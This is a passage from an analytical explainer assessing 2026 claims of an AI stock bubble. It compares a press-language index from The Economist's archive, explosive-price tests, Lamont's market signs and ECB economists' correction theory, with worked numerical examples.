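Even with the same magazine, the researchers would have to decide what counts as a usual score. Suppose the monthly score for speculation averaged 1.0 between 1843 and 2013, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and reached 1.8 in September 2026. That is four standard deviations above average, which the invented curve turns into a probability of 99 percent. But suppose *The Economist*'s writers have used stronger language about every market since 2014, raising the recent average to 1.4. September's score is only two standard deviations above that average, and the probability is 62 percent.

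If the newer articles came from another publication, the team would need to score both publications over the same period, such as 2004 to 2013. They could then adjust the new series until its average and spread matched those of the old one. Without that adjustment, a difference in house style could look like a change in the market.

Using market data would change the result much more. The team could have measured how the index moved with share prices and volatility before 2014, then entered the figures for 2026. In that case the September reading would not include any journalist's opinion of AI. The 97 percent would mean only that share prices had behaved as they did when *The Economist* used to write about bubbles, and Fama's objection that a high price proves little would fully apply. The index's record on past bubbles would also be much less relevant, because the team tested readings based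 on articles.

Given Grotteria's remark, newer articles are the most likely explanation, and "market data" may just be loose wording. But anyone who wants to rely on the 97 percent figure needs to know whether that explanation is right.

### Why 40 percent is also a high reading

Sputnik describes the dynamic factor model's 97 percent, up from 92 percent at the dot-com peak, as the most pessimistic estimate and says it isn't a consensus among researchers. The other two models each gave 40 percent. According to Sputnik's Afghan service, all three readings are close to or above their dot-com peaks. If that is right, the other two models can't have given much more than 40 percent in 2000, so their current readings would be about as strong a warning as they gave at the top of the dot-com bubble.

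September 2026 would therefore look like 2000 in all three models. The dynamic factor model would imply that a month that looks like 2000 almost always belongs to a bubble, while the other two would imply that it does two times in five.

Although 2000 did turn out to be a bubble, one case can't show that the lower figure is too cautious. If a well-calibrated model gives 40 percent to ten separate episodes, about four of them should be bubbles, and the dot-com boom would be one of those. To judge the model, we would need to know how the other episodes turned out, including any that were not bubbles.

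Techkoll, drawing on a report by the Swedish business news outlet EFN, describes 40 percent as far above the historical average. This gives a rough clue to the base rate, the share of months that belonged to a bubble. A logistic curve fitted to labeled months has an average probability over those months equal to that share. Earlier estimates of the share ran from 2.6 to 26 percent, depending on how the team counted. Few people would call 40 percent far above 26, so if the two models work this way, the base rate is probably nearer the lower end. If it were 10 percent, a 40 percent reading would be four times the average.

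### AI stocks or the whole market

The Intellectualist and 中财网 both apply the 97 percent to AI stocks. The researchers, as Wilkins quotes them, are less specific. They write that their method "warns of significant concerns about a financial bubble" and that current readings are at levels that have historically coincided with bubbles.

The researchers filtered the archive for articles about financial markets in general. Unless they added a filter for AI, the September reading covers speculation in every market that *The Economist* wrote about that month, including housing, government bonds and foreign shares. They would then have connected the result to AI only at the last step, when they decided which market the concerns in the articles were about.

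The researchers' case for choosing AI, as Techkoll reports it, is that AI shares have risen quickly while companies spend heavily on data centers and computing equipment, which raises the concern that speculative expectations account for part of the price. That is a sensible reason to suspect AI stocks, but it doesn't measure how much of their price is speculative.

A simple way to test whether the warning is about AI would be to recalculate the reading without the articles about AI. Suppose that 40 of a month's 230 financial articles are about AI and have an average score of 4, while the other 190 average 1. The month's average is about 1.5, but without the AI articles it would fall to 1. If 1 is normal, the warning is about AI. If the other 190 articles also averaged about 1.5, journalists would be worried about markets more broadly, and an investor who sold only AI shares would still be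 exposed.

According to 中财网, the researchers stress that AI has enormous productive potential but that investors are still working out what it is worth. They compare it to the internet, which succeeded even though many companies that raised huge sums to exploit it did not survive.

### London Business School's announcement

On November 25, 2026, London Business School published its article about the study, with the headline about a bursting bubble and a major market collapse. In the one-sentence summary, Grotteria and Othen put the chance of being in an AI bubble at 97 percent, without mentioning the other two models, and advised leaders to prepare for a crash. A chart at the top showed a stock index falling 2.6 percent in three hours.

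The headline goes against the researchers' warning, reported by Techkoll, that identifying a bubble is different from predicting when it will burst. Editors usually write headlines, so Grotteria may not have chosen this one, but his name is directly below it.

The advice to prepare is easier to defend, because preparing can make sense even when a crash is unlikely. Suppose a company will need to raise money next year. It can arrange a credit line now for $1 million, and it would lose $20 million if a crash left it unable to borrow. The credit line is worth buying if the chance of a crash is above 5 percent. The study's historical crash rate is 5.7 percent within six months, so this company should buy the credit line even in an ordinary year. The decision would be the same whether the probability of a bubble was 40 or 97 percent.

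Grotteria's argument that journalists are warning louder than usual would be more helpful if readers knew when that began. Landoni and Wang note that Google searches for "AI bubble" climbed markedly in 2025, and that *The Economist* was among the outlets that published their own analyses. If the index was already above 90 percent in late 2025, September's reading continued a long run of warnings rather than reflecting a jump in the summer of 2026. A chart of the monthly readings since 2014 would show which happened.

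The announcement may also affect later readings. An article about a 97 percent chance of a bubble is full of the language that the model detects, and coverage of the index produces more such articles. If the team updates the index for November and December, they will have to exclude articles about the index, or it will partly measure its own press coverage.

### How the news reports treated it

Some journalists were more careful than the school.

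| Account | Gave the 40 percent | What it told readers about timing |
|---|---|---|
| Sputnik | Yes | Major crashes have followed within six months only 5.7 percent of the time |
| The Intellectualist | Yes | No figure in the study measures the chance of an imminent crash |
| Techkoll | Yes | A bubble is not the same as a crash |
| 中财网 | No | AI-related shares have already fallen a long way |
| Wilkins | No | The bubble may be bursting now |
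| 24 Канал | No | The bubble will burst very soon |

The Intellectualist, which took the 40 percent figure from the technology publication Computing, mentioned mounting fears of a collapse in its headline but explained that the study doesn't forecast a recession either. Techkoll's short, AI-written article has a separate section on the difference between a bubble and a crash.

Wilkins wrote that if the 97 percent is right, "it's possible we're now witnessing the bubble's implosion". He presented this as a guess, but readers who didn't know about the 40 percent had no reason to doubt the 97 percent figure behind it.

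24 Канал and Вильтовский both drew on Wilkins's article, so the three articles don't independently confirm the story. 24 Канал dropped the uncertainty. After quoting Grotteria on how loudly journalists are warning, it concluded that the bubble exists and will burst very soon. According to the summary on its page, the economists forecast when this will happen, but Grotteria's quoted words don't mention timing. Вильтовский's headline was about how close the AI market had come to collapse, and he also left out the 40 percent figure.

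### The fall in AI stocks

By the time the school published its article, AI stocks had been falling for weeks. Landoni and Wang report that on October 19 the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks chip companies, was about 24 percent below its June high. The S&P 500 was still up for the year because companies outside the chip industry had gained. Landymore (2026), in *Economists Are Hyperventilating Over the AI Bubble*, cites a *Washington Post* report that Google lost half a trillion dollars of market value in one day in October, after its search advertising grew more slowly than forecast. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public on November 18 at a value of $1.5 trillion, but technology shares kept falling.

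On November 27, 中财网 said that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, was about 48 percent below its peak and that the Nasdaq was sharply down. It gave no source for the Nvidia figure and no date for the peak, so the figure may be unreliable.

People expect a fall like this after a bubble, but it can also happen without one. The $250 share in the earlier example was fairly priced if investors expected 6 percent growth. If news lowers that expectation to 5 percent, the value drops to $5 ÷ (0.08 − 0.05), or about $167. The share has lost a third of its value, though both prices were reasonable at the time. Google's disappointing advertising figures were news of this kind. So were reports, which Landymore also describes, that business customers were limiting spending on AI tools or switching to cheaper Chinese models.

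Nvidia's history shows the risk of treating a fall in share price as proof of a bubble too soon. Its shares lost about two-thirds of their value between November 2021 and October 2022, but by the middle of 2023 they were above their old peak.

The autumn fall is still evidence of a bubble. Suppose, using invented rates, that a fall this large happens within three months 20 percent of the time when there is a bubble and 5 percent of the time when there isn't. Seeing one then multiplies the odds of a bubble by four. That would raise a 40 percent probability to about 73 percent, and a 97 percent probability to about 99 percent. If the two rates were closer together, the change would be smaller.

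The fall is much weaker evidence of which model was right. With the same rates, someone who believed the 97 percent would have put the probability of a fall this large at about 20 percent, and someone who believed the 40 percent would have put it at 11 percent. The fall therefore favors the higher reading by less than two to one, which is very little when the two models' odds differ by a factor of about 48.

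Chip shares peaked in June, three months before the reading. If they were still falling in September, some of that month's articles were probably written in response to the fall. The index would then partly reflect a decline that had already begun, as it may have in March 2000. Comparing the September reading with those for May and June would show how much of the warning came before the decline.

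The public also learned of the September reading only in late November, when the fall in AI stocks was already news. If AI stocks had risen all autumn, the same 97 percent might have attracted little attention or a very different headline. It would be a much harder test of the index if the team published each month's reading as soon as the month ended and let others track its accuracy.

Even economists who believe AI stocks were in a bubble don't treat what happened in the autumn as final proof. Krugman (2026), in *Pop! Goes the Bubble*, compared AI stocks to the cartoon coyote who looks down, sees that nothing is holding him up, and drops. But he admitted he was less sure about this than he had been about the housing bubble 20 years earlier, because AI is a radically new technology and may not follow the historical pattern.

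## Other measurements of AI stocks in 2026

In 2026, other researchers looked for an AI bubble without using press coverage. Some tested whether share prices had grown explosively. Others looked at who was buying and selling shares, or at how earlier technology booms had ended.

### A test for explosive prices

Peter Phillips, Shuping Shi and Jun Yu published the most widely used price test in 2015. It starts from the idea of a random walk, in which each month's price equals the previous month's plus an unpredictable change. A random walk can drift upward, but its average step doesn't get bigger as the price rises. In an explosive series, it does. The basic equation covers both cases:

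x(t) = μ + δ × x(t−1) + u(t)

Here x(t) is this month's price, which researchers often divide by dividends or convert to a logarithm. The constant μ allows for steady drift, and u(t) is the unpredictable part. The series is a random walk if δ equals 1 and explosive if δ is greater than 1. The full version also includes a few recent price changes so that short-term momentum doesn't distort the estimate of δ.

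Suppose one share's price-to-dividend ratio goes from 50 to 55, 60 and 65 in successive months. It rises by 5 each month whatever its level, so δ is 1. Another share's ratio goes from 50 to 55, 60.5 and 66.6. It rises by 10 percent each month, so δ is 1.1. The ratios are close after three months, but after a year they would be 110 and 157.

Real prices are noisy, so δ can come out above 1 by chance. Researchers simulate thousands of random walks to see how high the estimate gets by chance alone, and typically call a real series explosive only if its result exceeds 95 percent of the simulated ones. The test is called "right-tailed" because only unusually high values count as evidence. Economists more often use the same equation to test for unusually low values, which indicate that a series tends to return to its average.

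A single test that covers both a boom and the crash after it can miss the bubble. Phillips, Shi and Yu therefore repeat the test for every possible starting date and keep the strongest result. With 100 months of data and a minimum window of 20 months, the last month alone requires 81 tests. A bubble begins when the strongest result rises above the threshold and ends when it falls back below.

### The seven largest technology companies

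In *Speculative bubbles in the recent AI boom*, Rerotlhe Basele, Phillips and Shi (2025) found bubbles between December 2022 and January 2025 in the Nasdaq and in six of the "Magnificent Seven" stocks (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla), but not in the seventh, Apple. They also found mildly explosive growth in Nvidia and Tesla between 2017 and 2021, before the release of ChatGPT.

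In a June 2026 follow-up, *From Innovation to Speculation*, Basele, Phillips and Shi again found clear signs of exuberance in most of the seven stocks, concentrated in a few such as Nvidia. They warned that index fund owners may wrongly assume their money is safely spread out.

In March 2026 the seven companies were worth about $20.5 trillion, equal to almost a third of the roughly $65 trillion that the whole US stock market was worth a few months earlier. Nvidia alone was worth $4.5 trillion. A fund that owned the whole market would lose about 3.5 percent if Nvidia's shares fell by half and nothing else changed, and about 16 percent if the shares of all seven did.

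### Separating volatility from a bubble

Share prices swing much more at some times than at others, and a few large upward moves in a turbulent period can look like explosive growth. In *Is There an AI Bubble?*, Cornell University statisticians Sarkar and Wells (2026) redesigned an older version of the test to deal with this. They set their threshold using simulated random walks whose volatility changes over time. To exclude brief signals, they count a bubble as having begun only if the result stays above the threshold for at least two consecutive calendar months, and as having ended only if the result stays below a separate threshold for a month.

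Sarkar and Wells applied this to daily prices for twelve companies: the Magnificent Seven, the chip companies TSMC, Broadcom, ASML and Micron, and the software company Palantir. For 2022 to 2026, the older test found explosive growth in eleven of the twelve, which they considered implausible. Their version found it in six: Alphabet, Nvidia, TSMC, Broadcom, Micron and Palantir. The bubble in TSMC began in September 2025 and those in Alphabet and Micron in October 2025, and all three were continuing when the data ended in April 2026.

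The older test found a bubble in Nvidia's shares from June to November 2023, when the price was swinging widely. Sarkar and Wells's test put the bubble later, though their paper gives its dates as January to August 2024 in one place and November 2023 to September 2024 in another.

The Cornell study found no bubble in the Nasdaq between 2020 and 2026, although the same method found one from April 1995 to September 2000. A local news report, *Cornell study finds bubble signs in some AI stocks* (2026), described this as a finding that the AI sector as a whole is not in a bubble. But the Nasdaq includes thousands of companies that have little to do with AI, and it leaves out TSMC, whose American shares trade on the New York Stock Exchange. The study didn't test an index of AI companies alone.

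Timing also helps explain the result. Nvidia's bubble ended about a year before TSMC's began, so the companies' prices never all exploded at the same time. An index can climb steadily when its members' prices surge at different times.

The results for individual companies are uncertain. A random walk has a 10 percent chance of looking explosive under the threshold, so about one of the twelve companies would pass by luck. When Sarkar and Wells calculated 95 percent confidence intervals for δ, only Micron's was entirely above 1. Their method also allows only one bubble per company, so it can't show whether Nvidia entered a second one after 2024.

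The result also depends on whether prices are measured in dollars or logarithms. For 1,000 trading days, or about four years, their threshold for δ is roughly 1.0007 a day. A share whose dollar price rose smoothly by 19 percent a year would reach it, though such growth isn't necessarily a bubble. Using logarithms avoids this problem, because steady percentage growth then becomes a series of equal steps.

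### When a justified boom looks explosive

Even a perfect test for explosive prices would not be a test for bubbles. The company in the opening example has $5 of earnings and an 8 percent required return. If investors raise their growth forecast from 3 percent to 4, 5 and then 6 percent, its fundamental value rises from $100 to $125, $167 and $250. The forecast rises in equal steps, but the price rises by $25, $42 and then $83. A price test could easily classify this rise as explosive, even though the share is never overpriced.

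*Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from *Bubbles Talk*, measured how often the Phillips, Shi and Yu test might detect a bubble where none exists. The team simulated stock markets in which a new technology temporarily raised the growth of dividends and prices always equaled fundamental value. The test should have given a false alarm in 5 percent of these markets. It gave one in 93 percent when the team used the logarithm of prices with its trend removed, and in all of them when the team used the price-to-dividend ratio.

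The team then tried to remove the technology's effect from real prices. They estimated how prices had moved with productivity, investment in information technology and patents before each boom, subtracted the part of the price that these factors could explain, and tested the rest for explosive growth. For the dot-com years, this removed a brief signal in May 1996 but left explosive growth from December 1999 to March 2000. For the AI rally of 2020 to 2025, no explosive growth remained, although Tesla and Apple still showed signs of it individually.

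This is weaker evidence against an AI bubble than it sounds. A bubble makes it cheap for companies to raise money, which they may spend on computers and research that leads to patents. Subtracting the effect of that spending then removes part of the bubble's effect as well as the technology's. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, and claim only to have limited how much explosive growth remains unexplained. They also found that the relationship between prices and their technology measures was unstable in both periods, which makes the subtraction less reliable.

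### Lamont's four signs

Owen Lamont, a portfolio manager at Acadian Asset Management and former finance professor, pays more attention to what people in the market are doing. Lamont, in *We are Not in an AI Bubble*, listed four signs:

- Prices are unreasonably high by historical standards and in the opinion of experts.
- Unusually many investors say that prices are too high but will keep rising.
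- Companies sell unusually large amounts of new stock and buy back little.
- Unusually many new investors enter the market.

At the start of 2026, Lamont thought three of the four signs were present, though he called the case for overvaluation plausible rather than certain. The missing sign was the sale of new stock. He gives it a lot of weight because executives know their companies well and tend to sell shares when the price is too high. At the peak in 2000, a year's new stock amounted to more than 5 percent of the market's value. In the year to November 2025, companies bought back more stock than they sold. "Maybe I should say there's not a bubble yet," he told Fortune (2026).

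By June he was warning of a "season of chaos", Fortune (2026) reported shortly before the rocket company SpaceX sold shares to the public. In November he put the probability of an AI bubble in the US stock market at 70 percent (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘70% chance’ we’re already in an AI bubble*). By then companies had issued a net $2.4 trillion of stock in twelve months, or 3.1 percent of the market's value.

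SpaceX accounts for $2.2 trillion of that, because Lamont counts a newly listed company at its full market value. Without SpaceX, the total is $192 billion, or about a quarter of one percent of the market. The Magnificent Seven issued a net $276 billion, so the remaining companies together must still have bought back about $84 billion more than they sold. The change Lamont had been waiting for came almost entirely from a few giant companies, several of which need money for data centers. He told Lichtenberg he wasn't sure whether companies were selling because shares were overpriced or because they had to pay for AI, and that it could be both.

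In *Waiting for the IPO wave*, Lamont wrote that it would not be a wave if only one of SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic went public. Anthropic has since become the second of the three to do so. But Lamont told Lichtenberg he would want to see hundreds of smaller companies go public, perhaps five a week, before he called a bubble with certainty. There were 90 such offerings in 2025, compared with 677 in 1996.

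Lamont's case for overvaluation grew stronger during 2026 because inflation-adjusted long-term interest rates rose by about one percentage point. If investors therefore require a 9 percent return from the example company instead of 8 percent, its fundamental value at 3 percent growth falls from $100 to about $83. Even so, he called the market "not absurdly overvalued".

The usual measures of valuation don't show clearly whether shares were expensive. Landoni and Wang report that in October 2026 the S&P 500 cost 41 times its average inflation-adjusted earnings over the previous ten years, which is very high. But it cost only 19 times the earnings that analysts expected over the next year, close to the ten-year average for that ratio. Analysts therefore expected earnings of more than twice the past decade's average, and whether shares were expensive depended largely on whether those forecasts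 were right.

### A correction without a bubble

In August 2026, five economists at the European Central Bank, writing in their own names, argued in *The AI boom* that AI stock prices will probably fall whether or not they are rational (Andersson, Breckenfelder and colleagues, 2026). They based this partly on a theory that Pastor and Veronesi published in 2009.

When a technology is new, its failure would hurt only a few companies, so investors can protect themselves by owning many others. Once the whole economy depends on it, spreading their money no longer protects them, because its failure would hurt almost every company at once. They therefore demand a higher return, which lowers share prices.

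Prices can therefore fall even when the technology succeeds and investors have made no mistake. Suppose the share in the example is worth $250 because investors expect 6 percent growth and require an 8 percent return. AI then does better than they hoped, and expected growth rises to 6.5 percent, but the required return rises to 10 percent. The share is now worth $5 ÷ (0.10 − 0.065), or about $143, a fall of 43 percent.

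If investors have been overconfident, prices will also fall, probably further. Andersson and colleagues conclude that a correction is likely in either case, although prices may rise a lot first and nobody can know when the correction will come. They are particularly concerned about European households, which have about €440 billion invested in US technology shares, mostly through funds.

As the post acknowledges, the theory doesn't predict a fall if profits grow fast enough to outweigh the higher required return. The claim that a correction is likely therefore rests heavily on only four examples: the railways, electricity, radio and the internet.

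### Which results conflict

| Source | Evidence | What it measures | Verdict | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press index | *Economist* articles | AI stocks, as reported | 97% or about 40% chance of a bubble | September 2026 |
| Basele and colleagues | Share prices | Magnificent Seven | Exuberance in most, concentrated in a few | June 2026 |
| Sarkar and Wells | Prices, allowing for volatility | Twelve companies and the Nasdaq | Bubbles in some companies, none in the Nasdaq | Data to April 2026 |
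| Chen and colleagues | Prices, minus estimated effect of technology | AI rally of 2020–2025 | No explosive growth left over | July 2026 |
| Lamont | Valuation, beliefs, share sales, new investors | Whole US stock market | 70% chance of a bubble | November 2026 |
| Andersson and colleagues | Theory and past technology booms | Stock market valuations | Correction likely, date unknown | August 2026 |

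The clearest conflict is over the Nasdaq, where Basele and colleagues found a bubble from December 2022 to January 2025 and Sarkar and Wells found none at any time from 2020 to 2026. The two teams also disagree about Microsoft and Amazon. They used the same prices for much of the period, so the difference must come mainly from their methods, particularly how they handled volatility.

Basele's team and Chen's team can both accept that prices grew explosively, but Chen's team thinks technology may explain the growth. They disagree about what the companies will eventually earn, so more price data won't resolve the dispute.

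The European Central Bank economists expect a correction even if there is no bubble, so they don't contradict anyone in the table. Chen's team could be right about the rally, and shareholders could still lose a lot of money.

Lamont's 70 percent covers the whole market. He defines an AI bubble as one triggered by AI breakthroughs, and such a bubble would almost certainly include AI companies, so anyone who accepts his figure should put the probability for AI stocks at 70 percent or higher. That is compatible with the press index's 97 percent but not with its 40 percent, unless the probability rose a great deal between September and November. Lamont reached his figure by personal judgment rather than by a formula.

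### Whether the press is an independent witness

When Nvidia's share price doubles, a price test will register the rise and a journalist at *The Economist* will probably write about it. If the press index and a price test both indicate a bubble, they may therefore reflect the same evidence.

Suppose a high press reading and a positive price test would each, on its own, raise the probability of a bubble from 10 to 40 percent. If they are independent, the two together raise it to 80 percent. But if the articles merely describe the price rise, adding them to the price test leaves the probability at 40 percent.

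The truth is probably in between, because journalists also report things that share prices don't show. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, found the most bubble-like conditions in privately owned AI developers, application companies with thin profits, and speculative data-center projects. Many of these have no daily share price to test, but a reporter can write about who is lending to them and whether they have any customers. Journalists can also judge whether a price rise is justified, which a test for explosive growth can't.

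The best way to find out what press language adds to price data is to compare booms in which prices rose by the same amount. Greenwood and colleagues studied 40 US industries whose stock prices had at least doubled, and 21 of them crashed. If *The Economist* had sounded more worried about those 21 than about the other 19 before prices peaked, its articles would contain information that the price rise did not. The coverage of the index doesn't mention a test like this.

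中财网 reported an 11 percent reduction in forecasting error for the Nasdaq. What this means depends on the forecast the team started with. If that forecast already used past returns and valuations, the improvement came from something else in the articles. If it used only the Nasdaq's average return, the articles may have helped just by describing how far prices had risen.

The index may also reflect some of the other evidence in the table. The European Central Bank post and the news about the Cornell study both appeared in August 2026. If *The Economist* discussed either in September, that probably raised the index, so the index would not be separate confirmation of those studies.

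Of these measurements, share sales depend least on the press, because they record what executives did. They still depend on prices, and Lamont found that companies sell more stock when shares are expensive.

The press and price evidence may be easier to tell apart when prices are falling. A price test stops detecting explosive growth once shares have dropped far enough, but the index could stay high because journalists are writing about the fall.
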